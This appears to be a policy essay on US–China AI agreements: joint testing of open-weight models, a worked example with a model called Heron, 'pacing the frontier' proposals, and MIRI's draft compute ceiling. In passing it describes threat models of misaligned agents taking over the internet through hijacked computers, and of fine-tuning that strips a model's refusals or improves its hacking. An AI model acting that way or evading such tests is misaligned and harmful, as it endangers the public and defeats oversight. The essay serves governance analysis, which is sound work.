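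Loke and Casper warn that either side may be tempted to use safety standards as weapons. The best protection is probably to agree in advance on what follows a bad result. The institutes could warn hospitals and power companies and tell the developer what they found, and the governments could promise not to use the joint findings to justify trade restrictions. That would be a real concession from Washington, which has made no such promise about its existing evaluations of Chinese models.

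### Testing before release

*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes the compulsory tests that Amodei proposed in June 2026. They would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and the government could block a release or reverse it. Amodei compares this to aviation, where regulators can ground unsafe aircraft, including those already in service. But the government could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, so for an open-weight model only the power to block a release would be of much use.

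A threshold based on training computation would also miss gains from fine-tuning, such as GLM-5.3's. An agreement could instead require developers to give notice whenever their own tests show a model within, say, ten percentage points of a dangerous level. Small developers would need a cheap standard test, since many have no security staff.

The same ability threshold could apply to open and closed models, but the resulting decisions would differ. Assessors would first measure each model without its safeguards, then give credit only for safeguards that still work in the form the developer plans to release. A closed model that crossed the threshold could still be sold with filters and account checks, while an open-weight model with the same score would have to stay unpublished.

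Open-weight developers would rightly object that such a rule helps their closed competitors, and negotiators should acknowledge this. But the developer could still sell access to the model as a service, and without the rule, an agreement would rely on safeguards that anyone can remove. Setting the threshold high enough that few models came near it would also limit the harm to small companies.

China may be less opposed to such tests than its position on openness suggests. The Center for American Progress quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm, and wants a working group to find out what the proposal means. Liu's list also includes the point at which training should stop. The center reports that Washington has exempted Chinese open-weight models from the framework it drew up under the June executive order, so American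 companies currently face more restrictions than Chinese ones. It concludes that the United States has mostly met CCTV's demand for equal treatment. Chinese officials are unlikely to be convinced, though, because the framework has not been published. The center adds that an Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier models from January 2028.

Deciding who may look inside the companies would be harder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as its employees, and Anthropic committed to this. Poe Zhao explains in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* (The Indian Express) that Chinese rules do not give independent evaluators a lasting place in laboratories.

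Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in December, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that even in the American version, the companies had let evaluators in but had not given them everything that employees can see, partly to protect intellectual property. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. This objection is sound, and it is stronger between countries, where an evaluator's findings may reach a government that has no power over the company.

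To test a model before an open release, an institute needs only a copy of the weights, which the developer plans to publish a few weeks later anyway. The developer can keep its training methods and unfinished models secret. This matters because if Anthropic hesitates to show everything to an American evaluator, DeepSeek is unlikely to show everything to CAISI. The objection about intellectual property is therefore fairly weak for open-weight models, though it is serious for closed ones. It becomes stronger if a model fails the test and its developer wants to keep the weights private after all.

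### One model under two agreements

Suppose a company in Shanghai has trained a model called Heron. The American and Chinese institutes have agreed on 400 hacking tasks, a token limit and a method of misuse fine-tuning, and they treat a 50% success rate as dangerous. Heron's true rate under these conditions is 48%, though nobody knows this yet.

Under an agreement on parallel testing, the company posts the weights on a Monday without advance notice. Both institutes download them by Wednesday, but the American team is busy with another model and begins a week late. After two weeks of work, the Chinese institute measures 47% and the American one 49%. They publish both figures on the thirtieth day and tell power companies, banks and hospitals to expect attacks of this quality. The company promises to test Heron's successor earlier.

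This could fail at several points even though everyone had access to the file. One institute might skip the fine-tuning for lack of time and report a reassuring score. A government might delay its result so its own intelligence services could use the model's abilities first. Someone might upload a version of Heron with better hacking skills on the tenth day, and the joint report would then describe a model that attackers had already replaced. If the score had been 70%, the institutes could have done little more than write a stronger warning.

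Under an agreement on tests before release, the company has to give notice 45 days before releasing Heron, because the model scored 46% on the company's own test. But a company that tests its model badly, with few attempts and poor instructions, may honestly report 35% and never enter the process. The institutes would therefore need the right to call in a model for testing if it seems stronger than its developer claims.

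The company then hands over the weights and publishes a digital fingerprint of the file. The Chinese government may refuse to let unreleased weights leave China, since a leak from the American institute would amount to a release. The American team could travel to China and run the tests on sealed computers there, or both teams could use a laboratory in a third country. In either case, someone would have to keep the test questions secret from the hosts.

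On the twentieth day the two teams agree on a score of 48%. With 400 tasks, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 43% and 53%. If the rule requires only a score below 50%, the company may publish. If the parties want to be fairly sure the true rate is below 50%, they have to lower the pass mark to about 45%. The next table shows how often a model would pass at that mark.

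| True success rate | Chance of scoring 45% or less |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | 98% |
| 44% | 66% |
| 48% | 12% |
| 50% | 2% |

The stricter rule stops nearly every model at the dangerous level, but it also holds back about a third of those whose true rate is 44%, and their developers will have some reason to complain. The parties have to choose between these errors before they know whose model is involved. The stricter rule seems better because a model held back by mistake can still be published later, while publication can't be undone.

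Heron fails, and the company asks for another test. It should be allowed one if it has changed the model. But if it could keep submitting the same file, with fresh tasks each time, a 12% chance of passing each test would give it a chance of 1 − 0.88^5, or about 47%, of passing at least once in five attempts. The institutes should combine the results of repeated tests instead of accepting the best one.

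The Chinese government now has to stop a company that it may have praised as a national success a month earlier. The American institute has no authority in Shanghai, so Washington can only complain or withhold what it promised under the agreement. If Beijing enforces the result, the company can weaken Heron's hacking skills and resubmit it, or offer the full model as a monitored service. If Beijing doesn't, the weights appear on Hugging Face, and the fingerprint proves that the company published the file that failed. That evidence would at least make the violation hard to deny, which most agreements on software could not do.

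### Slowing the frontier

Some people in the industry think that tests at release come too late, because AI systems already help build their successors inside the laboratories. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. According to the Center for American Progress, they asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, which did not define how pacing would work.

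Amodei gave two reasons in September for slowing down. He thinks progress has become much faster since the summer because AI is doing more of its own development, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what badly aligned agents may do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He believes spending an extra year or two on safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

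Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries. In the third step, the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". In November, he restated this step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) as pursuing cooperation with China on safety while keeping export controls. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes American legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

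Pacing raises a measurement problem. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. Fist, Khan and colleagues offer a more usable definition in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Governments would say in advance how much automation of AI research is dangerous. A company that passed that level would have reasons to move staff and computers from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks.

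A limit of this kind would at first bind mainly the leading closed developers. If they slow down and the open-weight developers behind them do not, defenders get less time between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and the first open one. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the open-weight developers before they caught up.

Neither government has shown much interest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump also refused and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to keep China out of AI governance. The Center for American Progress wants the United States to test Bessent's prediction by asking China.

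The evidence from China is mixed. In November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with its own goals and threaten human survival. But jacquesthibs notes that the article did not call for slower development. Z.AI also wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

### A ceiling on training

The most demanding draft agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superhuman AI. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops general AI from becoming more capable, potentially for decades. The researchers think that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction and that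 nobody knows how to make it safe.

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ceiling is low enough that developers could not train DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b again, since Scher and colleagues estimate that these took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations. By the earlier estimates of pre-training compute, two of the six K2 Horizon models from Abu Dhabi, the 32-billion and 375-billion versions, would exceed the ceiling, and the other four would need approval.

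The main text of the draft contains no rule on publishing weights. It limits future open-weight models by preventing anyone from training strong ones, and it tries to preserve access to today's AI. People could therefore go on using the weights they had already downloaded. They could also modify them. The draft would let anyone keep up to 16 chips of the H100 class outside monitored facilities. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 16 chips perform

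16 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second.

These chips would need almost five years to reach the banned level of 10^24 operations, which is the purpose of the limit. But fine-tuning K2 Horizon's largest model, with 24 billion active parameters, on a billion tokens takes only about 1.4 × 10^20 operations, which the same chips could in principle finish in six hours. An attacker could remove a model's refusals or improve its hacking without using a monitored facility. The draft is meant to prevent superhuman AI, and it would need to be combined with another measure, such as agreed tests before release, to address the misuse of existing open-weight models.

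Inspectors would verify the ceiling by controlling chips. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections, and the coalition would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Large groups of chips would have to move into monitored facilities, where inspectors would check, at first in person, whether the machines were running existing models or training new ones.

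A limit on computation would become less effective over time without a limit on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, something that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22, the level that needs no approval, in a little over four years. So the draft also forbids research that makes general AI more capable or would undermine verification, and inspectors would interview researchers capable of such work. Open-weight developers publish this kind of research along with their models, and much of it would become illegal.

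The draft acknowledges that its terms would give up the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors and create powers that a government could abuse. It argues that racing ahead is more dangerous, and that a private company with superhuman AI would concentrate power even more. This argument depends on the size of the risk. Someone who accepts the draft's 10% chance of extinction could reasonably accept the drawbacks, but someone who puts it at one in 100,000 would not, and no test of a present model can settle which estimate is right.

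Ryan takes nuclear arms control as his model. He argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections worked with enemies as well as friends, whereas Amodei's coalition of democracies would leave out places where the danger may arise. He also gives the best counterexample, the talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons, which collapsed in 2001 after a decade of work when the United States rejected the text.

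The comparison with nuclear inspections works fairly well for chips, which are expensive and come from few factories, but it fails for model weights. Inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, whereas someone can copy a model's weights onto a few hard drives and take them away, leaving the original in place. Even chips are harder to judge than uranium, because the same machine may switch between permitted and forbidden work within a day.

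Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk, argue in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that an agreement is unlikely to be a treaty, because the Senate would have to ratify it. They instead expect a deadly AI accident to push Trump and Xi into an emergency deal, but say the technology to verify China's compliance doesn't exist yet. Public opinion may already be moving toward such a deal. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

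Scher and colleagues would phase in their agreement, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The Institute for Progress likewise wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI ability and to prepare ways of verifying them. Such preparation is a small burden compared with a halt, and without it an emergency agreement would rest on trust. But if the accident came from an open-weight model, stopping new training would leave that model running wherever people had copied it. Scher and colleagues concede that controlling the use of a dangerous model that has already been trained would require more invasive measures than their draft contains.
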